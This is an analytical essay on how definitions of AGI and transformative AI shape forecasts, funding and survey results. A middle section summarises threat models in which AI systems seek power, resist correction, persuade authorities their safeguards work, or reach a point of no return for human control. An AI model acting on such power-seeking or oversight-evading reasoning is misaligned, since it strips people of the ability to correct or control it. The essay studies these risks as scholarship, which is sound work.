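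Researchers who want to track progress need something they can measure repeatedly. With Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, they can score two models and compare them long before either is AGI. Neither the charter nor the contest definition includes a scale, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether this year's model is closer to AGI than last year's. To make a scale, however, researchers must choose what to test and how to weight it.

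Forecasters need an event that someone can later judge to have happened or not. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one way to get such an event without a precise definition. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts called LEAP, wrote three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

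The method resembles OpenAI's panel of experts, in that people who could not define the event exactly chose judges to decide whether it had happened. Counting the votes will give the forecasting question a definite answer. But each panelist has to predict what other panelists will think as well as what AI will do, and their opinions could diverge from AI's actual progress if experts become harder to impress.

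The post's main complaint is that even the "slow" scenario describes AI that is at or near AGI, so people who expect less have no suitable option. Whether the complaint is right depends partly on the definition of AGI. In one passage from the scenario, factory robots can do precise, repetitive tasks that need "little adaptability". Machines with that limitation would leave a lot of physical work to people and would not meet the contest definition, however well the software did desk work.

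### Exceptions to the explanation

Purpose alone does not determine the vocabulary. Open Philanthropy had invented the term "transformative AI" for this kind of decision, but it asked its essay question about AGI and mentioned transformative AI as one of several related concepts that entrants could use.

Open Philanthropy probably chose the term "AGI" because of the contest's history and audience. It wanted to hear from people outside the organisation, including those who had already started essays for the Future Fund, so it accepted work published since 23 September 2022. More of these people would have recognised "AGI" than "transformative AI". The staff then added conditions about cost and strategic tasks to the footnote, which reflect a funder's concerns. The funder's purpose seems to explain the content of the definition better than it explains the choice of term.

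Some laboratory executives are another exception, because they have disparaged the term their companies depended on. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* notes that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before the companies put the expert panel into their agreement. Nadella had also been dismissive of companies that claim to have reached AGI.

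Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would rather aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and define what that means, than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The Decoder's objection that this lets Altman choose whatever performance goal he likes is fair until OpenAI publishes a test. Still, "AI researcher" is a narrower term than "AGI", and outsiders could check whether OpenAI still needed its human researchers.

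The executives' remarks are easier to reconcile with the explanation if a single company has several purposes. A contract needs a trigger, a research plan needs a target that engineers can work towards, and a mission statement may work better if nobody can say exactly when the mission is over. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) kept AGI in the company's mission without defining the term. It was published on 26 April 2026, a day before the amended agreement with Microsoft removed most of the term's contractual importance.

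*A Definition of AGI* is harder to explain by purpose. According to its website, Hendrycks wrote it with 32 others, including Tallinn, a donor; Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about current AI. They had different uses for the term but signed the same definition. This does not refute the explanation by purpose, because a person can sign a definition as a reasonable way of measuring something without using it for every decision. But it shows that people with different interests can agree on a definition when they have a reason to.

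Many researchers have no use for the term AGI. Someone working on medical imaging or machine translation can choose between research projects without asking whether a system is general. In a 2025 survey by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, 77% of respondents gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly, according to a summary in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them from universities and a fifth from companies. The question forced a choice between compatible aims, so it does not show that 77% opposed building AGI.

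### Who knows what AGI stands for

People who argue about the definition of AGI may overestimate how many others know the term. In late 2024 the AI researcher Leo Gao bet his friends that half the people at NeurIPS, the largest gathering of AI researchers, would not know what AGI was. He asked people at random in the conference hall what the letters stood for, as he recounted in *My hobby* under the name nablatheta. Of the 38 who answered, 24 (63%) knew. Others guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one suggested "Amazon general intelligence".

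Gao surveyed only 38 people, all strangers he stopped in a corridor. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been from about 47% to 77%, so his original guess of half is still possible. He left out two other people who said they knew but walked away before he could ask what the letters meant. Counting both as correct would raise the result to 65%, and counting both as wrong would lower it to 60%.

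Some respondents may have pretended not to know. A researcher who considers AGI a marketing slogan might say no to avoid a conversation about it, although Gao thought those who said no seemed confused rather than dismissive. Language may also have affected the answers at an international conference, even though most papers in the field are in English.

Gao repeated the survey with 115 people at NeurIPS 2025, but the text of his post gives no percentage for that round. If the share were similar, the larger sample would reduce the margin of error to about nine percentage points. It would not fix the other problems, because Gao still chose whom to stop.

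In both rounds he was careful to ask what the letters stood for, not what the term meant. A person can expand the abbreviation without having any definition in mind, and two people who expand it correctly might disagree completely about whether such a system already exists. The surveys therefore measure familiarity with a label. Larger surveys about AI can have the same gap when they ask for a date or an opinion without asking respondents what they take the term to mean.

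Gao stopped asking people outside the conference about the abbreviation "AGI" after informal questions to passers-by suggested that almost no Americans knew it. He instead paid a polling company to describe superhuman AI to people and ask whether it would ever be possible. In mid-2025, 25% said yes, and about half a year later 35% did. Pollsters need a description that people understand in a few seconds, and this one let him measure the change without teaching anyone the term AGI.

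People's answers still depend on how the AI is described. When Gao asked about building superintelligent AI, 6% thought it was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one. When he asked about AI that repeatedly improves itself, the figures were 12% and 69%. Reporting either result as "public opinion about AGI" would mean choosing a definition of AGI for the respondents.

### Funds named after transformative AI

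Funders used the term "transformative AI" more in 2026, at least in the names of their funds. EA Funds, which pools donations for projects associated with the effective altruism movement, closed its Long-Term Future Fund and opened a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The new one started with about $1 million and hopes to raise much more. It makes early grants, usually below $150,000, to people and organisations that larger funders might consider too small or too speculative.

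Its announcement doesn't define transformative AI, so applicants have to work out what is eligible from a list of subjects. The main ones are technical AI safety and governance, and a minority of grants may go to questions such as whether digital minds could be sentient. Biosecurity and nuclear risk are eligible only where they involve AI. Because funding depends on this list, a definition would add little in most cases.

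A definition would help in some cases. Someone who wants to study the loss of call-centre jobs, which falls far short of Muehlhauser's standard, cannot tell from the fund's name whether the subject is eligible. It is also unclear whether "post-AGI governance", a phrase used in the announcement, concerns the same machines as transformative AI.

The fund's name used to refer to the people its grants were supposed to help, including those born centuries from now, but it now refers to a technology. A donor who gave to the Long-Term Future Fund out of concern for future generations might support work on engineered pandemics for the same reason, but the new fund excludes most of that work. EA Funds says this is because there are fewer good opportunities and its staff have limited expertise.

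Coefficient Giving uses the term in a similar way. *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026) explains to his relatives and friends why AI might soon transform society and why its present direction worries him. Rosenfeld, a deputy director at Coefficient Giving whose responsibilities include its Navigating Transformative AI fund, wrote the letter in April, and the organisation published it in May for readers new to these arguments. The introduction uses "transform" in the ordinary sense and does not mention the industrial revolution or Karnofsky's conditions.

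The use of "transformative AI" seems to have changed since 2016, when Karnofsky used a definition of it to decide whether AI should be a major priority. The current funds have already made that decision, so they can use the term as the name of a field. This causes problems when someone cites a forecast based on the demanding definition to support a fund whose name uses the term much more loosely.

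### Whose assumptions the words carry

Critics object that people who adopt this vocabulary also adopt the assumptions of whoever promoted it. The AI Now Institute argues that companies' pitch to investors centers on the claim that AI will soon transform society. Barfield (2025) reports in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’* that many researchers regard executives' claims that human-level AI is near as marketing. If these critics are right, someone who asks only when AGI will arrive already assumes that companies are on the way to it.

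The same AAAI survey gives this objection some support, since 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That judgement was about the methods of 2025 and could be wrong, but it shows that researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive, while much public discussion assumed it would be soon.

Companies can have opposing interests in declaring AGI. Under the Microsoft agreement, a declaration would have freed OpenAI from obligations and deprived Microsoft of valuable rights. Investors' interests also depend on what they own. A company can profit from saying that AGI is close but lose money if a partner convinces a panel that it has arrived.

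A person can also use the word without sharing the companies' hopes. Open Philanthropy's contest asked about AGI as a possible cause of human extinction, which seems unlikely to promote a product. Critics could answer that warnings may also attract investors by making the technology seem powerful. Perhaps they do, but any accurate warning about a powerful technology would have the same effect, so the effect doesn't help determine whether a warning is accurate.

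The philosopher David Thorstad, who has criticised the effective altruism movement's arguments, raised a more specific objection to funders' influence. In a comment on the contest, he asked Open Philanthropy to include outside judges, saying that it had strong and unusual views about AI and that deliberation within a like-minded group tends to make the group's views more extreme. He added that foundations offering scientific prizes normally put at most one or two of their own people on the panel.

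A staff member replied that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided against them because the prizes were for essays that informed its own thinking, which an outsider would find harder to judge. The staff member agreed that groupthink was a real concern and described a separate project with people who disagreed with the organisation about AI risk. Other commenters supported the decision, and one argued that a judge with very different views might reward arguments that were useless to the grantmakers.

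Thorstad answered that arguments which persuade Open Philanthropy are not necessarily good ones. This seems right, and it applies to definitions as well as forecasts. In the later rounds, a third of the judges' assessment depended on how much an essay clarified the underlying concepts. The judges all worked for the organisation that had written the definition, so an entrant who thought the concept was confused had to convince people who were already using it to make decisions.

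The contest question referred to losing control of "an AGI system", and a commenter asked whether this meant a single machine with a clear means of control or could include many interacting systems. A staff member replied that losing control of a whole ecosystem of AGIs would be an acceptable topic. The wording had suggested a disaster involving a single system, though the staff did not require this, and entrants who never read the comments may have written only about that case.

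## Which definition matters for existential risk

Open Philanthropy asked about AGI in its essay contest, although its staff said their real interest was the threat to humanity's existence. AGI is an imperfect proxy for that threat, because an AI system could be dangerous years before any machine could do nearly all valuable work, and a system that could do all that work might never act against people. Anyone worried about a catastrophe therefore has to decide which event to forecast, and it may be neither AGI nor transformative AI.

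Several people have proposed alternatives. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, suggested estimating when the last chance to prevent a catastrophe will come. Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky each defined abilities that could bring a catastrophe closer, as did the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo later founded.

### The last chance to act

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that people planning their careers should estimate when the "point of no return" will come, the day on which those trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it much. Suppose a student expects machines to seize political control in 2040 and plans a research career that would start to produce useful results in 2038. If nobody could change the outcome after 2036, those results would come two years too late, even though humans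 would still be running the world.

Kokotajlo describes three ways this could happen. A laboratory might have an unreleased superhuman AGI that nobody knows how to make safe, while rivals are about to build and release their own. Weaker systems might be so profitable that politicians refuse to slow development, even though safety research is falling behind. Or AI that is good at little except persuasion might have made public debate so partisan that no company or government listens to warnings.

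In the persuasion example, the point of no return comes before AGI and probably before transformative AI. In the example of the unreleased system, it comes after someone builds AGI but before anyone uses it. It could also come decades after both AGI and transformative AI, if people controlled AGI at first and later became careless.

The point of no return is the most useful date for someone planning a career, but it is very hard to forecast, and no test would show that it had passed. Kokotajlo accepts that influence might fade over several years and that the decline might already have begun. The date also depends on whose influence counts, since safety researchers might lose all influence over a company that a government could still shut down.

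### Why economic growth could come too late

Economic growth is much easier to measure. But Kokotajlo objected to using it for timelines in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), because the abilities that speed up the economy may differ from those that cause a point of no return, and may take more or less time to have their effect. Suppose that in 2030 one AI becomes good enough at politics to silence its critics within a year, while others become good enough to automate much of the economy, but only after people spend six years building robots and factories. The point of no return would come in 2031, five years before growth accelerated.

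Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect something like this. Political or military skill might turn out to be easier to develop than the skills to run an economy. New abilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that cost a million dollars a day could still be worth running as the secret strategist of a political faction, but to automate ordinary jobs it would have to be cheaper than the people who do them. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI to themselves. And a power-seeking AI might at first only need to convince the authorities that its safeguards worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid, rather than conquer anything.

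He also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Many of the peoples they conquered had lost the chance to prevent European domination long before then. Kokotajlo admits that the analogy is far from perfect, and one precedent is weak evidence of how often events happen in this order.

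Some of his argument does not apply to Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which he quotes as an example, because a system can meet that definition before anyone builds the factories. But the differences in skill and price still matter. An AI that was good only at politics and cost a million dollars a day could end people's chance of controlling AI without being able to make the world economy grow ten times faster.

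Kokotajlo considers the objection that growth should accelerate first because there are many more ways to make money with AI than to seize power with it. He replies that faster growth would require automating an unusually large share of human work, perhaps 30% (an illustrative figure). By then, he thinks, AI might well have the abilities for at least one kind of point of no return. Neither side can show which abilities will come first. In 2020 he called his arguments inconclusive and said that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerated. In a later review of the post, he wrote that it would probably come before, and that most of the risk from AI lay in scenarios where it did.

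### Systems that could seek power

To forecast a point of no return, someone has to predict which systems could cause one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, concentrates on systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
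- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is accurate enough to predict what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the physical world.

He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He derives these properties from his account of the danger. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well and understands power may have a reason to seek it. If its objectives conflict with what people want, it also has a reason to stop them from correcting it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup.

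The last two properties exclude many impressive systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plans its moves, but its model of the world contains only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan at a user's request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance its own objective.

Carlsmith deliberately did not require AGI. An APS system could be better than any human at hacking and persuasion but very bad at bookkeeping, so it could arrive before AGI. It could also arrive after AGI, because an AGI that matched the typical skilled adult at everything but beat the best humans at nothing would lack advanced capability. A collection of such AGIs would lack it too, and would also lack agentic planning if the systems had no objectives.

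Carlsmith also had a reason not to use "transformative AI". Any AI that disempowered all of humanity would count as transformative in Karnofsky's original sense because of that effect. Carlsmith wanted to forecast disempowerment, so he needed a term that described its cause. Transformative AI could also arrive before APS systems if tools that do not plan, such as programs that design materials or medicines, changed society first.

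### AI that does the research

Karnofsky later proposed something more specific than transformative AI in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), which he called PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He hoped the term would avoid some of the "unnecessary baggage" in debates about AGI, since he thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

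Karnofsky's reasoning resembled Davidson's. He thought AI that could do every step of research would find ways to make more and better AI, which would speed up research again. He expected PASTA to emerge gradually as a collection of programs. Some might write papers, others check them for errors or originality, and "manager" programs divide up the work.

PASTA could be dangerous whether or not it obeyed people. Karnofsky imagines a system that is rewarded in training whenever it gains control of more electric power, because such gains often accompany technical progress or profit. It might learn to pursue electric power for its own sake, and people might not notice until the system was very capable. Even without such a fault, people could use PASTA to produce biological weapons or robot armies.

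PASTA could arrive before AGI because it would not have to teach children or argue in court. It could also arrive after AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, since an AI with the abilities of a well-educated adult might be unable to do original research. An AI limited to mental work would also need people or robots to run its experiments. Karnofsky expected PASTA to transform society, so under a definition based on actual effects, transformative AI would arrive with PASTA or somewhat later. If cheap AI first took over most ordinary jobs, transformative AI could come before PASTA.

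Karnofsky soon identified a weakness in his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he considered that AI might automate only 99% of what scientific and technological progress requires. If people still had to do the steps that took the other 1% of the time, research could become at most 100 times faster. An AI that fell just short of PASTA could therefore still speed up research enormously, and someone who waited for complete automation might miss most of the change.

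### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project defines a series of events instead of a single one. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses "AGI" only as a loose label for the whole series, because people define the term differently. In the table, "AGI" follows Hinton's definition, AI that is at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | When it could arrive relative to AGI |
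|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the programmers at a company building AGI | Before, if its skill is mostly in coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace the company's human researchers too | Before, if its skill is mostly in AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | Before, for the same reason |
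| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With or after |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | With or after |

The group chose these milestones because it expects the causes of progress to change between them. With an automated coder, a company can run experiments faster but still relies on people's "research taste", their skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human's taste, so the company no longer needs human researchers, and further progress depends mainly on the AI's improvement and computing power. Superintelligence follows within months in some of the group's simulations, while in others progress slows until the company gets more computing power.

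Each milestone also has a test. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts the automated coder milestone as reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. For the superintelligent researcher, the group measures skill in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people's abilities vary, because percentiles cannot distinguish well between minds that all beat almost everyone. If the company's best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher has to be nine above it.

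None of the milestones has to coincide with transformative AI. A superhuman AI researcher could exist for months or years before growth accelerated. Even an AI that matches every top expert might at first be too scarce to transform the economy. To meet that milestone, it must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. However, it only needs to be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once, using half the country's computing power for AI. Conversely, narrower systems could transform society before any AI could match experts in every field.

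The milestones describe skills, and an AI could pass all of them without wanting power. The milestones matter for existential risk mainly because they affect how much time people have to react. As Carlsmith notes, if automated research made AI improve very quickly, people would have less time to learn from early failures and correct them. The group's dates for the later milestones deserve less confidence than its dates for coding, because the group describes how it converts skill at AI research into general ability as very rough.

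### Different disasters need different abilities

Carlsmith wrote that he had never heard of a good threshold of ability that was both necessary and sufficient for the danger, and he doubted that one existed. He chose a low threshold, which includes some systems that might pose little threat even in large numbers. A higher threshold would exclude those systems but also miss some that could cause a catastrophe.

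The difficulty is greater for someone worried about every kind of AI catastrophe. A terrorist who wanted to release an engineered virus might need an AI that was excellent at biology. The AI would not need to plan or have objectives of its own, because the terrorist would supply the plan and the objectives. Carlsmith's probabilities leave out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people.

For people to lose control permanently, an AI would need objectives of its own, an understanding of power and enough skill to overcome human resistance. It would not need skill in biology if it could win by hacking, persuasion or making itself economically indispensable. Reliability would matter much more than in an advisory tool, because one early mistake could expose the AI.

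A small group that wanted to rule permanently would need a different kind of AI, one that could do the jobs of soldiers, police and officials. Rulers have always depended on these people, who can refuse to obey, and replacing them would remove that check on power. Such AI would be more useful to a dictator if it had no goals of its own. Making AI reliably obedient would therefore reduce the risk of losing control of it but could increase the risk of permanent dictatorship.

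The abilities an AI would need to gain power also change over time. Carlsmith points out that its chance of success depends on the opposition it faces as well as its skill. A system that could break into most of the world's computers in 2021 might fail later against networks defended by other AI systems. A system that meets a fixed threshold of ability could therefore be dangerous in one year and manageable ten years later.

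A single threshold would work well enough if all the important abilities arrived together, but the uneven capabilities of current systems are evidence that they won't. Kokotajlo allows for the possibility that they will, with AI going quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well and cheaply. Todd suggests replacing "AGI" with several separate events, including the automation of coding, AI research, scientific research and the manufacture of AI's own chips and power supplies. This suits people who work on one kind of danger. For example, someone trying to prevent engineered pandemics should care when AI becomes good at biology, even if it is still poor at office work.

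The point-of-no-return definition covers every kind of disaster only because it leaves out the cause. A forecaster would still have to estimate how likely each cause is and how quickly its effects could become irreversible.

### The same risk under two definitions

People who agree about the danger can still report different risks from AGI if they define it differently. Suppose that by some date there is an 80% chance of AGI on a loose definition and a 30% chance on a strict one, and that any system that meets the strict definition also meets the loose one. Suppose also that only strict AGI can cause a catastrophe, and that the total probability of a catastrophe by the same date is 6%. The probability of a catastrophe by that date, given that AGI has arrived, is then 7.5% on the loose definition and 20% on the strict one.

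These probabilities are easier to follow as 1,000 equally likely futures:

| Futures included | Number | Number with a catastrophe | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Those with loose AGI | 800 | 60 | 7.5% |
| Those with strict AGI | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The same 60 futures end badly in every row. The risk "given AGI" is higher under the strict definition only because that definition leaves out 500 futures in which AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe. One person could put the risk given AGI at 7.5% and another at 20%, even if they disagree only about what "AGI" means.

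The calculation goes wrong when someone takes the date and the risk from sources that define AGI differently. Multiplying the 80% chance of loose AGI by the 20% risk from strict AGI gives 16%, or 160 catastrophes instead of 60, because it treats all 800 futures with loose AGI as if they were as dangerous as the 300 with strict AGI. The calculation also needs the chance that a future with loose AGI has strict AGI, which is 300 ÷ 800, or 37.5%. The correct risk is then 80% × 37.5% × 20% = 6%. The opposite mistake, multiplying the 30% chance of strict AGI by the 7.5% risk from loose AGI, gives only 2.25%.

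Carlsmith's published estimates change with the condition in the same way. He gave the six steps of his argument probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier steps were true. Multiplied together, these give about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. (He raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.) The first step is that APS systems become possible and affordable to build. If that happens, the original numbers imply a risk of about 8%. If people also have strong incentives to build the systems, his second step, the risk is about 10%.

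Using a strict definition throughout avoids the arithmetic mistake, but it can leave out some of the risk. Suppose that 20 of the 500 futures with loose AGI but no strict AGI also end in catastrophe, perhaps because someone uses a narrow system to make a weapon. The total risk is then 8%, but multiplying the chance of strict AGI by the risk from strict AGI still gives 6%, which leaves out a quarter of the catastrophes.

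### What the contest question left out

In its 2023 contest, Open Philanthropy asked how likely an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI would be if AGI were developed by 2070, but it also accepted essays about related concepts such as PASTA. An essay about PASTA might estimate the risk accurately without answering the question about AGI, because the futures in which PASTA is developed are not the same as those in which AGI is developed.

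An entrant would have had the same problem with Carlsmith's figures. The 8% implied by his original estimates is the risk given that APS systems are feasible by 2070, and AGI in the contest's sense is probably harder to build. Suppose an entrant gave this AGI a 40% chance by 2070 and thought that four of Carlsmith's five percentage points of risk came from futures that had it. The risk given AGI would be 4 ÷ 40, or 10%. That figure would also cover only catastrophes before 2070, whereas the contest set a deadline for AGI but none for the catastrophe. If AGI were built in 2069, the figure would include only catastrophes in the following year. One commenter planned to count catastrophes up to the end of the century.

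The meaning of "catastrophe" was uncertain too. Another commenter asked whether it included a future that was merely much worse than it could have been. A staff member replied that this was debatable, and that entrants could consider only clearer cases, such as extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. Two entrants who agreed about AGI could therefore have given different answers if only one of them counted a comfortable but permanently limited future as a catastrophe.

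The question also excluded some disasters. Kokotajlo describes a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought and is poor at handling objects, but is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. It fails the contest's definition on cost and probably on physical work. If it caused a point of no return in 2035 and nobody ever built cheaper AI, that future would not count towards the answer. A future in which people used a narrow AI to kill everyone would not count either. If cheap AGI followed by 2070, the future would count as one with AGI, but the entrant would have to decide whether the expensive system that caused the catastrophe was "an AGI system".

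Open Philanthropy's judges gave answers from about 5% to about 50%. Different definitions could explain some of that range, but in the example with loose and strict AGI, the two answers differ by a factor of less than three. To produce a tenfold difference in the same way, loose AGI would have to be ten times as likely as strict AGI. The judges also shared a written definition, so they probably disagreed about the danger itself.

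Asking for the total probability of an AI catastrophe by a fixed date would avoid most of these problems, because nobody would have to decide whether a system was an AGI. Carlsmith similarly thought that his overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 was less ambiguous than the separate steps behind it. But a total of 6% could come from a 6% chance of AI that is certain to cause a catastrophe or a 60% chance of AI that has a 10% chance of causing one. A funder might respond very differently to the two cases, so it would still need separate estimates of timing and danger, both based on the same definition.

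## How far forecasts move when the definition changes

Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive can differ because forecasters have different events in mind, answered differently worded questions about nearly the same event, or disagree about how fast AI will improve. Differing definitions cannot explain all of the variation, because the judges of Open Philanthropy's contest shared a definition and still disagreed widely. Most comparisons mix the three causes, since each forecast comes from different people answering a different question. A few surveys keep either the people or the event the same, so their results can be used to estimate how much each cause matters.

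### Every task or every job

The largest effect of wording appears in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues, and about 15% replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about the risks would not be especially likely to respond. The group also paid respondents. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected advanced AI sooner and replied less often than others, so a representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates.

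AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of two similar questions. One group of 1,714 estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other group of 774 estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counted as automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopted them.

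Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, which gave a probability for every year, and then averaged the curves. They report the year when the average probability reaches 50%, which was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that about 10% of those invited replied and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies. The new dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations.

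| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Over those eight years, the date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier. In each of the four surveys, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by at least 56 years.

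In every survey, researchers expect full automation decades after HLMI. The order of the dates is stranger than the size of the gap, because full automation should become feasible no later than HLMI. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, cutting and stitching. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon does, and likewise for every other job. Full automation might even come before HLMI, if some tasks that are hard for machines are not part of anyone's job.

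Something in the questions must have produced most of the gap between the two groups, because random assignment should have given them much the same beliefs about progress. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what it was, and Portfolio reports that the cause was still unclear after the 2024 survey.

The questions differed in more than their use of "task" and "occupation". Only respondents who received the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so someone who expects a world war might give a later date for full automation. But this difference is unlikely to explain much of the gap. In the 2023 survey, respondents put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so the chance by 2037 was probably around 30%. They put the chance of full automation by 2037 at only 10%. If the two events were the same and disruption accounted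 for the whole gap, respondents would have had to think there was about a two-in-three chance that a disaster would prevent automation before 2037.

The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a particular nurse or diplomat may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do everything. The phrase "every task" in the HLMI question doesn't suggest a particular job, and an AI researcher may think first of benchmark tasks. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some respondents about HLMI after the same list of occupations.

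### Years or probabilities

The forecast date also depends on how respondents are asked to give it. AI Impacts gave half its respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. It gave the other half a set of future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked how likely the event was by each. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

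This 17-year difference arose even though the definition stayed the same, and it is larger than the 13-year drop in the combined date for HLMI between 2022 and 2023. The drop was still real, because AI Impacts used both formats in both surveys. Even the 34-year answer was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. A change between two surveys with the same wording is therefore better evidence than either date alone.

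Most reports of these surveys give only the forecast for HLMI. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, admitted that her headline figure "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation, although the two concepts were similar. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 data and combines the answers to both questions. This is reasonable if the questions describe the same event and their wording merely shifts people's answers earlier or later. But if respondents understood them as different events, the combined date isn't a forecast of either one.

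*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap from the 2023 survey but gives the wrong definition of HLMI. It describes HLMI as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is the definition from Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey. Under that definition a long gap would be natural, because a machine could match typical workers in most professions long before it beat everyone in all of them. A reader of the review would conclude that researchers had distinguished sensibly between an easy target and a hard one, when they had actually given very different dates for two targets of nearly equal difficulty.

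### When one forecast limits another

A forecast for one kind of AI can sometimes set a limit on the forecast for another. If every system that meets a strict definition also meets a loose one, the strict event cannot be more likely than the loose one by the same date:

P(strict event by year t) ≤ P(loose event by year t)

Someone who sees a 30% chance that machines will be able to do every desk job by 2035 must see at least a 30% chance that they will be able to do most desk jobs by then. The first probability sets only a minimum for the second, which could be 31% or 99%. Similarly, someone who sees a 60% chance of machines that can do most desk jobs can see no more than a 60% chance of machines that can do them all. The looser event must also reach a probability of 50%, or any other level, no later than the stricter one.

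In 2016, Karnofsky cited Müller and Bostrom's survey on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in support of his forecast for transformative AI. He considered HLMI "mostly a more restrictive concept", so the survey's probabilities could serve only as a minimum for transformative AI, since a narrower system might transform the world without qualifying as HLMI.

The word "mostly" weakens the argument slightly. Some machines that could carry out most professions would not have been transformative, for instance because they cost far more than people. When one event doesn't guarantee the other, the minimum is a product:

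P(transformative AI) ≥ P(HLMI) × P(transformative AI, given HLMI)

The survey's average answer gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2034, so its chance by Karnofsky's deadline of 2036 was only a little higher. If nine in ten futures with HLMI also had transformative AI, a 10% chance of HLMI would imply at least a 9% chance of transformative AI. To reach 10%, Karnofsky would then have had to count transformative AI from narrower systems or rely on his other evidence. The median answer supported his forecast better because it gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2024.

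A minimum is only as reliable as the forecast it is based on. Karnofsky thought there were serious distortions in survey forecasts in both directions. Respondents might project past progress forward without allowing for the rapid growth in AI research, which would make their dates too late. They might also be too optimistic about technical problems outside their own fields, which would make their dates too early.

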